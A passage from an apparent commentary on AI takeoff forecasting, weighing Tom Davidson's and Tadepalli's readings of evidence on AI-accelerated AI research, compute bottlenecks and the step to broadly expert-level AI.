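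The AI R&D progress multiplier holds compute fixed, so it leaves out acceleration from extra chips, even if Anthropic bought them because of AI. AI arguably still caused that acceleration, which may be enough for a safety threshold. The distinction matters in a takeoff model because AI may quickly make researchers ten times faster, while a company can't get ten times as many chips in a few months.

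Tom Davidson interprets the same assessment differently. He sees it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better models provide more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the link from better models to labor is much stronger than he had believed, and the link from effort to better models is a little stronger.

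For the link from labor to total effort, he argues that a roughly twofold speedup without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Compute could still become a bottleneck later. His argument assumes that only labor has sped up. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute has also grown faster than before, the acceleration is much weaker evidence about whether labor can replace chips. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing how its experiment compute has grown.

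Davidson is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be, but he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if progress does not keep accelerating.

Tadepalli also sees Google DeepMind's recent success as evidence against a large effect from AI assistance. DeepMind's new Gemini models have closed much of the gap with Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models, which would be surprising if better internal models gave those two companies a decisive lead in research speed. But DeepMind may have caught up by using more compute, and the gap between the companies' unreleased models could still be large.

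His remaining objection is to the last step of the forecast, from SAR to AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. People who expect this step to take a long time often argue that AI companies will struggle to collect data on work outside AI research. METR studied how fast Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks, so its findings give those people little reason to change their minds, even if AI research is close to full automation.
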